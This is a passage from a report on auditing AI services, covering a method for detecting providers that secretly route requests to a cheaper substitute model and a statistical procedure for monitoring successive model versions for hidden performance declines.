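*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a harder case, where a provider secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable each returned answer is under that copy. Honest providers use different settings, which shift these measurements for all answers together, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch and then counts the answers that still look unusual.

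With 200 requests, the method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that ran the advertised model. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the model's developer. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

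A service can also get worse without any change to the model. For example, a test of the model's identity would not have detected Claude Code's reasoning-deletion bug. These tests are best used as a cheap way for a customer to decide when to run a proper evaluation.

### A monitoring procedure

A developer that wants to catch a hidden decline can begin by testing every version on the same set of items. It should keep the full outputs as well as the scores, in case a better grader becomes available. The items become less informative as answers leak into training data or engineers tune the system to them, so the developer should replace some of them regularly. It should run the current version on the new items before the next update arrives, so that the two versions can be compared.

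The test should use the same servers, instructions, software and reasoning setting as customers do, with a second run at any lower reasoning setting they can choose. It should include long and interrupted sessions if customers have them. Running the unchanged version twice will show how much of any difference is noise.

Evaluators should break results down by task type, but they then need enough items of each type. If 1,000 items cover five types equally and 10% of answers flip, the minimum detectable effect is 6.3 points for each type, compared with 2.8 for the whole set. It makes sense to include more items for the types where mistakes do the most harm. Anthropic's early tests missed a 3% drop that it later found with a broader set of evaluations. If 3% means three percentage points, about 870 items would have given an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the same flip rate, provided the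 change affected those kinds of items.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A developer that runs a one-sided test at the 5% level every week has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by 52 solves this but raises the minimum detectable effect with 1,000 items from 2.5 points to 3.9. A solution that sacrifices less sensitivity is to test again on fresh items after an alarm, and to act only if the second test also shows a decline. This lowers the chance of a false alarm over the year to about 12%. Either test may miss a real decline, but a decline that persists will be tested for again the following week.

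Evaluators should compare each version with an old baseline as well as with its immediate predecessor. If ten updates in a row each lower the score by half a point, a test that can detect a 2.5-point drop will probably pass most of them, even though the system has lost five points in total.

Once a decline is confirmed, the developer has to find its cause, and a release often contains several changes. The developer can undo one change at a time and repeat the paired test to see which changes matter. Sometimes either of two changes is enough to cause the decline, so undoing just one brings no improvement. The developer can check for this by starting from the old version and adding each change separately.
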